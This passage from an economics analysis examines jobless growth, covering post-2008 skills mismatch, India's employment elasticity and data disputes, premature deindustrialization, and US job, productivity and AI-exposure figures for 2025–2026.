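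The best evidence against a lasting skills problem is that mismatch between industries rose sharply in the recession, then fell almost back to its earlier level by 2011, when about 9 percent of the labour force was still unemployed. The same happened on a smaller scale after the 2001 recession. Mismatch explained 23 percent of the rise in unemployment then, so Groshen and Potter's argument about jobs moving between industries has more support for that recession than for the later one.

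Edward Lazear and James Spletzer reached a similar conclusion in 2012. They argued that neither shifts between industries, nor changes in the population, nor mismatched skills could explain the high unemployment, and that mismatch had fallen as quickly as it rose. They used an older index, which counts how many of the unemployed would have to change fields to match the vacancies. In the example of the builders and nurses, 60 of the 100 would have to switch, although mismatch cuts hiring by only 20 percent. Şahin and colleagues prefer their own index for this reason, but both indexes rose and fell with the recession.

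Wage growth also gave little sign of a shortage of suitable workers. Such a shortage should have led employers to bid up pay in the fields where jobs were plentiful, but Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, observed in November 2012 that pay gains were subdued in most industries and parts of the country.

By the end of the 2010s, low unemployment and low inflation had settled most of the argument. In early 2011, Federal Reserve economists thought the natural rate of unemployment might have risen from about 5 percent to as much as 6.7 percent. By late 2019 unemployment was 3.5 percent, the lowest in about 50 years, and inflation was still below 2 percent. Most of the people who supposedly had the wrong skills had either found work or stopped looking for it.

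### Men who stopped looking

Many men of prime working age had stopped looking for work long before 2008. About 97 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in the mid-1950s, compared with about 89 percent in 2019. At an unemployment rate of 4 percent, about 93 of every 100 men would have had jobs in the mid-1950s and about 85 in 2019.

Men's participation in the labour force also fell during Europe's unemployment crisis. Blanchard and Summers report that it dropped 6 percent in the European OECD countries between 1975 and 1983, while it hardly changed in the United States. The gap in unemployment rates therefore understated how much worse Europe was doing.

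In a 2020 review, the economists Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney tried to rank the causes of the fall in the American employment rate between 1999 and 2018. Ageing explained a large part of it. They attributed the fall among young and prime-age adults mainly to weaker demand for workers, caused mostly by imports from China and, to a lesser extent, by industrial robots. Wider use of disability benefits had a smaller effect, and higher minimum wages and the growing number of people with prison records had smaller effects still. They thought there was too little evidence to judge several popular explanations, including better video games and drug use.

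This evidence moderately supports the idea that trade and technology pushed people out of work for good. It rests largely on local comparisons, which miss national gains, as in the American robot study. It also covers only the last part of the decline in men's participation, which began more than 40 years before Chinese imports surged. Part of the decline reversed between 2014 and 2019, when prime-age men's participation rose by about a percentage point as jobs became easier to find. This suggests that some of the men outside the labour force were waiting for a better job market.

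### Barr's warning about AI

In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026), a February speech, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr considered whether AI could raise unemployment permanently, which earlier technologies had not done. If AI permanently reduced demand for many kinds of jobs, Barr argued, unemployment could stay high even in a healthy economy. Interest rates can deal with a shortage of spending but not with the structural causes of unemployment. Those would require retraining and other policies outside the central bank's control.

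Barr expects the disruption to be painful but fairly short. In the gradual scenario, which Barr thinks fits the evidence so far, unemployment might rise because workers lack the right skills, until education and training catch up. In a second scenario, a "jobless boom", AI agents replace many professional and service workers and a large share of the population becomes practically unemployable. The mismatch index would be a poor way to detect that outcome, because it compares where the unemployed are with where the vacancies are and could stay low if vacancies disappeared in every field at once.

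The current figures don't show a jobless boom. *AI is changing the relationship between US economic growth and employment* (Yu Xiang, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and that unemployment was 4.1 percent. Vacancies had fallen from about two per unemployed person in early 2022 to about one by mid-2025, while unemployment rose by only around half a percentage point. That looks like a movement along the Beveridge curve as hiring cooled, since structural unemployment should have left many vacancies unfilled.

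Yu cites a Cleveland Fed study from November 2026, which found that unemployment had risen in occupations more exposed to AI, relative to others, mainly because people there found it harder to get a new job. Difficulty finding work also kept unemployment high after 2008, when the main cause was weak demand, so the finding doesn't show whether jobs have been lost for good or hiring is only slow. In the euro area, unemployment rose from 6.3 percent in October 2025 to 6.6 percent a year later, and that rise could also have either cause.

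Barr admits that central bankers may not be able to tell in time whether the natural rate of unemployment has risen, and mistakes in either direction are harmful. Suppose unemployment rises to 6 percent. If the natural rate has also risen to 6 percent and the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates to bring unemployment back to 4 percent, the main result will be inflation. If the natural rate is still 4 percent and the Federal Reserve does nothing, 2 percent of the labour force, over three million people, will be out of work unnecessarily. If Blanchard and Summers are right about hysteresis, some of those people may never return to work, and the natural rate would then rise because the Federal Reserve wrongly assumed it already had.

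## Is growth in poorer countries jobless?

India's unemployment rate was 3.1 percent in 2025, lower than the American or euro area rate, according to the statistics ministry's official survey, the *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (MoSPI, 2026). The rate is low mainly because few Indians can afford to be unemployed. People without savings or benefits farm a small plot, sell things in the street or help a relative while they look for something better. The survey also counts people as employed if they worked for as little as 30 days in the past year. Unemployment is higher among people who can more easily wait for a good job, at 6.5 percent for those with at least a secondary education and 13.6 percent for young people in towns.

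Where nearly everyone who needs an income does some kind of work, total employment tends to follow population. It is more useful to ask whether growth moves people into better-paid jobs outside farming, and the employment elasticity can be a poor guide to this. In a country with 60 farm workers who each produce £1 a day and 40 town workers who each produce £4, total output is £220 a day. If ten farm workers take town jobs, output rises 14 percent and the elasticity is zero. If instead ten people who had stayed at home start helping on family farms, and each adds 30p, output rises only 1.4 percent, but employment rises 10 percent and the elasticity is about 7.

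Farm work can also expand because the economy is doing badly. *Is Jobless Growth Valid in Türkiye* (Akusta, 2025) cites a study of East Asia by Hanusch, who found that Okun's law holds outside farming but is reversed for farm jobs.

### India's falling elasticity

Tejani (2016), in *Jobless growth in India*, found that the employment elasticity dropped sharply between 1978 and 2010, especially after 1994, when market reforms were under way. It fell for both formal jobs and total employment. *Estimating Employment Elasticity of Growth for the Indian Economy* (2014) put the elasticity at 0.18 to 0.20 after the reforms, and *Structure and growth of employment* (2019) put it at 0.1 for 2003–2015.

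The most striking figures come from IHD's *India Employment Report 2024* (2024), a joint report by the Institute for Human Development in Delhi and the International Labour Organization. Growth rates are in percent a year:

| | Output | Employment | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2012 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| 2012–2019 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 2019–2022 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.95 |

These elasticities are simple ratios, which can mislead as Glyn's British figures did. Even so, India met the strict definition of jobless growth from 2012 to 2019. Manufacturing lost a few jobs although its output grew 7.4 percent a year. Total employment was flat while the population grew, and many women left the labour force.

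Total employment was flat between 2012 and 2019, and the elasticity was close to zero, but many workers left farming. IHD's growth rates imply that farm employment fell by about 32 million, while employment in construction, services and other non-farm work rose by about as much. Over the next three years the elasticity was almost 2, but many people were returning to farming because the pandemic had destroyed other work, and output per worker fell 2.5 percent a year.

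IHD links the weak job growth before 2019 to a rise in capital per worker of more than 6 percent a year. Possible reasons include foreign competition, which pushed firms to copy labour-saving methods from richer countries, and tax breaks and cheap loans that made machines less expensive. Rising inequality may also have shifted spending towards goods that take little labour to make.

These results depend on the years and surveys used. Kant, in *India's employment*, argues that the current survey, which began in 2017–18, is not comparable with the older ones, so the period from 2012 to 2019 spans a break in the data. That break probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Even if the 2019 survey had missed 5 percent of workers, employment would have grown about 0.7 percent a year, an elasticity of about 0.1.

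### Did Indian growth bring jobs after 2018?

The number of Indians in work has risen quickly since 2019. The table uses IHD's counts for 2019 and 2022 and MoSPI's for 2025, all for people aged 15 and over.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, millions | 467 | 545 | 616 |
| Share in farming, percent | 41 | 45 | 43 |
| Share self-employed, percent | 52 | 56 | 56 |
| Share in regular paid jobs, percent | 25 | 22 | 24 |

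Of the 78 million workers added between 2019 and 2022, 56 million were in farming and 63 million were self-employed. Those 63 million included 35 million unpaid helpers in family businesses, many of them women in villages. Regular paid jobs rose by only 2.5 million. Meanwhile, output per farm worker fell about 4 percent a year.

Ghatak, Jha and Singh (2026), in *Rise of Unpaid Family Helpers*, conclude that hardship, not growth, drove people into work. They calculate that unpaid helpers rose from 12.4 to 17.1 percent of all workers between 2017–18 and 2023–24, and account for almost two fifths of the rise in the employment rate. They estimate what a helper produces by comparing self-employed people who had a helper with similar people who didn't. Those with a helper earned about 50 rupees a day more, while a casual labourer earns about 300. After inflation, self-employed people without hired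 staff also earned 8 percent less in 2023–24 than six years earlier.

Goldar and Aggarwal found that families with unpaid women workers spend about as much per person as families with only paid workers. On their view, helping in the family business may be a choice. Ghatak and colleagues object that the two kinds of family may differ in other ways.

The low value of helpers' work is good evidence that these are poor jobs, but weaker evidence about why people took them. A woman with no other offer might gladly earn an extra 50 rupees a day even if her family was not in trouble. The real pay of casual labourers rose 19 percent over the same six years, which would be surprising if millions of desperate people were looking for any work.

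*Growth In India Jobless Or Job Full Observations From Empirical Data* (2025), published by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that India's growth has not been jobless. It cites figures from KLEMS, a database from India's central bank, showing that employment rose by 170 million, or 36 percent, between 2016–17 and 2022–23. The government's Press Information Bureau had already publicised the claim in 2024.

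The claimed increase of 170 million, or 36 percent, implies about 640 million workers in 2022–23, more than the official survey counted even in 2025. KLEMS also draws on that survey, so it is not independent evidence. ThePrint reported that the economist Santosh Mehrotra asked how the database could show 80 million new jobs in three years when the survey showed 30 million. Even if the claim were correct, output per worker would have grown only about 1 percent a year, which is slow for a country at India's income level.

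Some pessimistic claims are weak too. Afridi (2025) reports that India's working-age population has grown by about 90 million since 2017–18 and employment by about 60 million, and describes a shortfall of 5 million jobs a year. But only about half of working-age Indians had jobs, so about 45 million new jobs would have kept the employment rate steady, and 60 million raised it. All such totals are uncertain, because India last completed a census in 2011 and statisticians have to multiply survey percentages by a projected population.

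The recent figures are more encouraging. Multiplying the 2025 shares by the total number of workers gives about 145 million regular paid jobs, 27 million more than in 2022. Of the roughly 72 million workers added since 2022, only about 18 million were in farming. MoSPI warns that results since a new sample design in January 2025 may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones, so part of the improvement may not be real. However, the share of self-employed workers had already begun to fall in 2024.

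*India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, which covers people aged 15 to 59 and their work in the past week. By this measure, India had 104 million more workers in 2025 than in 2018–19. Farming accounted for more than 40 million of the increase, nearly all of them self-employed, and paid jobs outside farming accounted for 38 million. Paid work grew most among mining and construction labourers, who increased by 14.8 million, compared with 2.4 million for software, database and network professionals. Medium-skill jobs hardly grew. The occupations most exposed to AI were still adding workers.

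India has not had jobless growth since 2019, but growth has moved people into good jobs only slowly. The World Bank reported in 2024 that 59 percent of working-age people in South Asia as a whole had a job, compared with 70 percent in other developing regions, and that the region had the lowest share of women in work.

### China, South Africa and Turkey

China shows that a country can do well with a very low employment elasticity. By official figures, its output grew about 10 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, while employment grew about 0.5 percent a year. Farm employment fell by about 80 million, and other employment rose by about 120 million, or almost 3 percent a year. China needed few additional workers overall because so many of its farm workers could produce more elsewhere.

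South Africa's main problem has been too little growth. Between 2014 and 2024, output grew less than 1 percent a year, while employment grew slightly faster, from about 15 million people to 17 million. The labour force grew faster still, and about a third of it is now unemployed. Open unemployment is much higher than in India, partly because apartheid left most Black South Africans without farmland and because few people run small informal businesses.

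Akusta concludes from data for 2000–2022 that growth in Turkey is not jobless, because unemployment was lower when farming, industry, construction or services made up a larger share of GDP. But shares of GDP don't measure growth. If every sector grew 10 percent in a year, the shares would stay the same and Akusta's equation would predict no effect on unemployment. When one sector's share rises, another's also usually falls. Akusta estimates that in the long run an extra point of GDP in industry lowers unemployment by 4.1 points and an extra point in services lowers it by 3.7, so a shift of one point from services to industry would lower it by only 0.4 points.

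The equation also estimates about 16 coefficients from only 23 years of Turkish data, so the result is weak evidence either way. Akusta's review cites a study by Ceylan and Şahin, who found that Turkish unemployment rises quickly in recessions but falls more slowly in recoveries. That pattern looks more like a jobless recovery than jobless growth.

### Why factories now employ fewer people

Countries that became rich in the 20th century mostly did so by moving farm workers into factories, where the work paid better and required little education. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, studied 42 countries from about 1950 to the early 2010s to see whether this route is closing. Manufacturing's share of jobs normally rises and then falls as a country develops. Before 1990, the typical peak was 21.5 percent of jobs, at an income of about $12,100 a head in 1990 prices. Since then it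 has been 18.9 percent, at about $4,400. South Africa's share peaked in 1981 and India's around 2002.

Rodrik considers three causes: labour-saving technology, trade and a shift in demand towards services. In a country that trades little, better factory technology can reduce factory employment for the reason Bessen gives, which is that people don't buy enough extra goods when prices fall. A small country that trades freely is different, because it can sell more goods abroad without pushing down the world price. In Rodrik's model, manufacturing's share of jobs then rises or falls with this sum:

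change in the world price of manufactures + productivity growth in manufacturing − productivity growth elsewhere

If factory productivity grows 3 points a year faster than productivity elsewhere in the economy, but the price of manufactures falls 4 percent a year relative to other goods and services, factories lose workers. Without the fall in price, better technology at home would have added factory jobs, and weaker demand at home would have made no difference, since factories could export the surplus. Rodrik therefore blames trade more in developing countries and technology more in rich ones. But technology can also harm poor countries through trade, because more efficient factories abroad push down the world price of manufactures.

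The differences between countries support a role for trade. After allowing for income and population, Rodrik found that manufacturing's share of jobs after 2000 was about 9 percentage points lower than in the 1950s in countries that mainly export manufactures, and 12 points lower in the others. Its share of output, adjusted for price changes, hardly changed among the exporters but fell 12 points in the others. Asian countries largely avoided the decline in factory jobs, while Latin America did worst. This evidence is not decisive, because a country whose factories do well for any reason is likely to export more manufactures.

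The decline in manufacturing's share of jobs may not be permanent. Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021), in *A manufacturing renaissance*, used newer data on 51 countries and found that the share rose between 2010 and 2018, from 11.9 to 13.4 percent in developing Asia and from 7.2 to 8.4 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. They found no such recovery among only the countries in Rodrik's sample, so the result depends partly on which countries they include.

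The new African factory jobs were mostly in small, unregistered firms that served local customers. Some of these firms use modern methods and could become more productive, but others have little room to grow. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that only about 24 percent of new workers in the region find paid jobs of any kind.

Even the basic trend is hard to measure in many African countries. In Ethiopia, manufacturing employment grew 2.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2013 according to the labour force survey, but 14.6 percent a year between 2006 and 2014 according to surveys of small industry. In International Labour Organization estimates for Burkina Faso, the share of workers in farming drops from about 80 percent in 2006 to about 30 percent from 2014 because the later surveys took place in the dry season. Following a 2013 decision to count only work for pay or profit, the organization's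 estimates now also leave out farmers who mainly feed their own families, so a country can seem to lose millions of jobs while the same people keep farming.

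## Is the United States growing without adding jobs in 2025 and 2026?

American job figures are much more reliable than India's, but they can change a great deal after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025. It cut the total to 181,000 after checking its monthly survey of employers against tax records, according to the January edition of its report *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is 15,000 jobs a month, and it raised total employment, which is 158 million jobs, by 0.1 percent in a year when output grew about 2 percent. A single year is too short to meet the strict definition of jobless growth, but otherwise 2025 fits it. Hiring picked up a little in 2026, and employers added about 750,000 jobs, or half a percent, in the year to November.

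Slow growth in the number of people available for work probably explains most of the weak job growth. Employers have also been reluctant to hire. AI may be part of the reason in some office jobs, but its effect is hard to see in the national figures.

### What the official figures show

US GDP grew 2.1 percent in 2025, down from 2.8 percent in 2024, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis figures that Quartz reported in March 2026. In September the agency revised its figures back to the start of 2021, as its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* explains. The table compares annualized GDP growth with the average number of jobs added each month. The GDP figure for the third quarter of 2025 predates the September revision.

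| | GDP growth, percent | Jobs added per month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, first quarter | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 4.0 | 34,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 4.4 | 23,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 0.2 | −17,000 |
| 2026, first half | 2.5, then 2.2 | about 65,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 4.3 | about 79,000 |

In the middle of 2025, output grew at an annual rate of more than 4 percent while employers added fewer than 35,000 jobs a month. Total employment fell in the fourth quarter because of government job losses. Government employment fell by 153,000 in October, largely because federal employees who had accepted an offer to resign left the payroll, while private employers added 13,000 jobs that month.

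Federal job cuts and health care hiring account for much of the 2025 total. Health care added 33,000 jobs a month, or about 400,000 over the year. Federal employment fell by about 290,000 between October 2024 and December 2025. Even if all the federal losses came in 2025, the rest of the economy added fewer than 80,000 jobs that year.

Business productivity jumped in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour grew 3.6 percent, then revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. Output also grew 4.9 percent, and hours did not change. These are annual rates, so the gain within the quarter was about 1.2 percent. Over the previous three quarters, productivity had grown at an average rate of about 1.6 percent. Since hours usually lag behind output, one quarter of fast growth with no extra hours is weak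 evidence of a lasting change.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its earlier figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The labour force was 1 million smaller than a year earlier.

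Unlike the jobless recoveries of 1991, 2001 and 2009, this period did not closely follow a recession. The last American recession was in 2020, and employers had regained all the lost jobs by 2022. Explanations based on permanent layoffs in a slump, such as Groshen and Potter's, therefore don't apply.

### How much could the figures change?

The Bureau lowered its estimate of total employment in March 2025 by 898,000, an unusually large revision. Before seasonal adjustment, the revision was 0.5 percent, compared with a typical 0.2 percent. But most of the error dated from 2024, so the old figures were already about 630,000 too high when 2025 began. The survey is weak at covering new firms, which take time to enter the sample, so the Bureau estimates the jobs they create with a model. It has since changed the model to use current survey information every month.

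The next revision looks much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) suggests that the job count for March 2026 is 79,000 too high. If the Bureau spreads that evenly over the preceding 12 months, estimated job growth for 2025 will fall to about 120,000. The slowdown in hiring is therefore unlikely to be a statistical error.

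Output growth also looks genuine. Statisticians can measure the economy by adding up incomes instead of spending, and the two totals should match. In the third quarter of 2026, the income measure grew 4.4 percent and GDP, the spending measure, grew 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The figures for hours are less certain. In the survey of employers, the total weekly hours of private employees rose 1.3 percent between October 2025 and October 2026. In the productivity figures, hours in nonfarm business rose only 0.2 percent in the year to the third quarter. The productivity figures also include self-employed people and unpaid family workers, which may explain some of the gap. If hours had really grown 1.2 percent, productivity would have grown about 1.4 percent over the year instead of 2.4, and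 growth would look much less jobless.

Monthly changes are too noisy to interpret on their own. The Bureau considers a change in payroll jobs statistically significant only if it is larger than about 122,000, so the survey can't reliably distinguish a loss of 6,000 from the expected gain of 90,000. For employment in the household survey, the threshold is about 650,000.

The fall of 1 million in the labour force, from 171.5 million people in November 2025 to about 170.5 million in November 2026, is also doubtful because the Bureau adopted new population estimates between those dates. The Bureau first reported that 62.5 percent of adults were in the labour force in January 2026. It put the October figure at 61.9 percent but described participation as little changed since January, so the new estimates must account for most of the drop. Many of the missing workers probably did not leave in 2026,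 and may have retired or left the country earlier, or never have been there.

### How many jobs does the country need?

Whether 15,000 or 60,000 jobs a month is a bad figure depends on break-even job growth. A rough estimate needs only three numbers from the October edition of *The Employment Situation*, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the population aged 16 and over grew by 128,000 in the month, that 61.9 percent of it was in the labour force, and that 4.1 percent of the labour force was unemployed. If the additional people were typical, the country needed:

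128,000 × 0.619 × 0.959 = 76,000 new jobs

Ageing lowers break-even job growth. If retirements reduce the participation rate by 0.2 percentage points a year in a population of 276 million, about 46,000 people leave the labour force each month. About 44,000 of them would have had jobs, so break-even job growth falls by that amount, to 32,000 a month.

Population growth is the least certain of the three numbers because the monthly figures are projections. They could be too high if immigration has fallen further than the statisticians assumed. The table shows the effect of cutting population growth by about half.

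| Population growth per month | Break-even jobs, steady participation | Break-even jobs, participation falling 0.2 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128,000 | 76,000 | 32,000 |
| 60,000 | 36,000 | −8,000 |

In the bottom right corner, employment could fall every month without raising the unemployment rate.

The unemployment rate provides a check on break-even job growth that doesn't depend on population projections. Between January and December 2025, employers added 21,000 jobs a month, and the unemployment rate rose from 4.0 to 4.4 percent. Over the next 11 months they added about 64,000 a month, and the rate fell back to 4.0 percent. If break-even job growth was the same in both periods, it was between 21,000 and 64,000 a month, probably around 43,000. This is only a rough guide, because break-even growth may well have changed and the unemployment rate is itself a survey estimate.

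A break-even of 43,000 is higher than the near-zero estimate by Cheremukhin and colleagues for late 2025, but both are far below their estimate of 250,000 for 2023. If the break-even were still 250,000, adding 64,000 jobs a month would have left the country 2.2 million jobs short after a year and raised unemployment by about 1.3 percentage points. Instead, unemployment fell in 2026 while jobs grew at that pace. This is strong evidence that slower growth in the supply of workers explains most of the drop in job growth since 2023, though it doesn't fully explain 2025, because unemployment rose that year.

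Fewer workers should also slow output, so labour supply can't explain why the economy kept growing. Productivity growth explains that. Output per hour rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the same rate as in the late 1990s, when hours worked also grew fast and jobless growth was not a worry. When hardly any workers are joining the labour force, productivity growth at this ordinary good pace looks like jobless growth.

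### Too few workers or too little hiring?

Economists disagreed about November's figures along these lines. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or close to full employment and could not add many jobs because few people were out of work. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Both views imply slow job growth, but a shortage of workers should push up pay and make jobs easy to find, while weak hiring should slow pay growth and leave unemployed people searching for longer.

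The Bureau's figures give some support to each view. The first three rows are in millions of people, and the last two are percentages.

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployed after losing a job or finishing a temporary one | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.17 |
| Out of work for 27 weeks or more | 1.45 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| Want work but stopped looking because they believe there is none | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
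| Unemployment rate | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The number of people who had lost their jobs was slightly lower in October 2026 than in January 2025, so firms were not carrying out mass layoffs. But the number who had been out of work for more than six months rose by a third, which supports Long. The number of discouraged workers fell, which supports Weinberg. It should have risen if people had left the labour force mainly because they could not find jobs.

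Pay growth also supports Long's view. Average hourly earnings grew 3.7 percent in the year to January 2026, 3.1 percent in the year to October and 3.0 percent in the year to November, when inflation was about 3.7 percent. Employers who were short of staff would normally raise pay faster. A broader measure, which includes benefits and bonuses, rose 4.2 percent in the year to the third quarter, slightly faster than prices, so pay may be keeping up with prices better than hourly earnings suggest.

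Inflation supports Weinberg. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports that consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October on the Federal Reserve's preferred index, and 3.3 percent without food and energy. Prices do not usually rise that fast when many workers are idle, though other costs can also push them up.

The figures suggest that growth in both the supply of workers and the demand for them slowed. Demand slowed more than supply in 2025, when unemployment rose, but the reverse was probably true in 2026.

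Demand for workers may be weak partly because firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 and then let staff numbers drift down. By Gordon and Sayed's figures, hours worked grew faster than output in the two years after the third quarter of 2020. This left firms with about 1.4 percent more hours than output growth alone would have required, equivalent to more than two million of today's jobs. Gordon and Sayed argue that firms were only making up for excessive layoffs. If so, the economy as a whole had no surplus of workers to shed, though some industries could still have had one. Employment in professional and business services stopped falling in October 2025 and has since risen by 269,000, which is consistent with some firms having finished reducing staff.

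### Growth led by AI investment

According to Brown, spending on AI data centres and software drove much of the upward revision to GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Such investment can raise output a lot while employing few people. Suppose an economy produces £1,000 with 1,000 workers, and its computing industry makes £50 of this with ten workers. In one year, computing output grows 30 percent and the industry hires one person, while the other industries grow 0.8 percent and hire nobody. Total output rises 2.3 percent and employment rises 0.1 percent, so output per worker rises 2.2 percent. But nobody has lost a job to a machine, and 99 percent of workers have become only 0.8 percent more productive.

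Growth in the second quarter of 2026 resembles this example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lists property, information, durable goods manufacturing, and finance and insurance as the largest contributors to growth. The information industry, which includes software publishers and data processing, lost 33,000 jobs between August and October. Property adds a lot to GDP through rents, including estimated rents for owner-occupied homes, and generating that income takes hardly any workers.

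Imports limit how much the investment boom adds to growth. If a firm spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, American output rises by only $40 million. In the third quarter, American consumer spending and business investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8 percent. GDP grew more slowly, at 4.3 percent, partly because imports rose.

The boom has also created some jobs. Manufacturing lost jobs in 2025 but has added 101,000 since that December, including 7,000 in computers and electronics in October 2026. Output per hour in manufacturing fell 0.1 percent in the year to the third quarter because hours grew slightly faster than output. Factories were therefore not the source of jobless growth in 2026, and all of the gain in business productivity came from other industries.

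### Is AI replacing workers?

The Burning Glass Institute, a research group that studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on its pre-pandemic path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and compared it with the actual number, about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. So a little under half of the shortfall is an actual decline in jobs, and the rest is predicted growth that did not happen.

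The researchers say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." In the year to June 2026, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI heavily, but it hardly changed across the whole economy.

The comparison with the old trend can't show that AI is responsible. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. The decline began in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, which is very early for firms to have reorganised their offices around AI. Slower growth of the workforce may also explain some of the missing growth. But lower immigration should have reduced hiring more on building sites and in restaurants than in offices, so it can't easily explain why white-collar jobs shrank while others grew.

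Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, that is about 36,000 jobs a month over the three and a half years since April 2023. This is large compared with today's job growth, but small compared with the fall of about 200,000 a month in the break-even number.

Payroll records allow a more careful test. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, who had helped to name the great decoupling, worked with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen on data covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. The first version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. Employment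 of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and did not appear in those where they use it mainly as an aid.

The 13 percent comes from comparing occupations within the same firm, so a firm that cut hiring in every occupation when interest rates rose would not produce the result. This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring of some workers. But firms that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 may have cut them first for reasons other than AI.

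The study also shows why a fall in young workers' employment may barely change the national figures. If two million young people work in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent fall would mean 260,000 fewer jobs. That is less than 0.2 percent of the national total, and gains among older workers could easily hide it. The Cleveland Fed's November 2026 findings on unemployment in exposed occupations also point to slow hiring rather than layoffs.

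Those who doubt that AI explains much of the drop in hiring can point to the national figures. Productivity growth since late 2019 has been close to its long-run average, and a wave of automation should have pushed it well above that. Graduates do much of the work that AI can now do, but their unemployment rate fell from 2.9 to 2.6 percent between January and October 2026. Professional, scientific and technical firms, among the heaviest users of AI, added 33,000 jobs in October. And if slow growth in the workforce explains most of the drop in hiring, AI can explain only a small part of it.

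The point about productivity is weaker than it looks, because the kind of automation that Acemoglu and Restrepo consider most harmful to workers adds little to output. The 4.9 percent productivity growth in the latest quarter could also be the start of faster growth, though one quarter can't show that. The figures for graduates cover everyone aged 25 and over, so they leave out most of the young workers in the Stanford study.

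Goldman Sachs economists suggested in October 2025 that the full effect of AI on jobs might not appear until the next recession. That would match the pattern Jaimovich and Siu found for routine jobs. If they are right, the lack of layoffs in 2026 is only weak evidence that AI will do little harm to employment, because there has been no recession since firms began using it.
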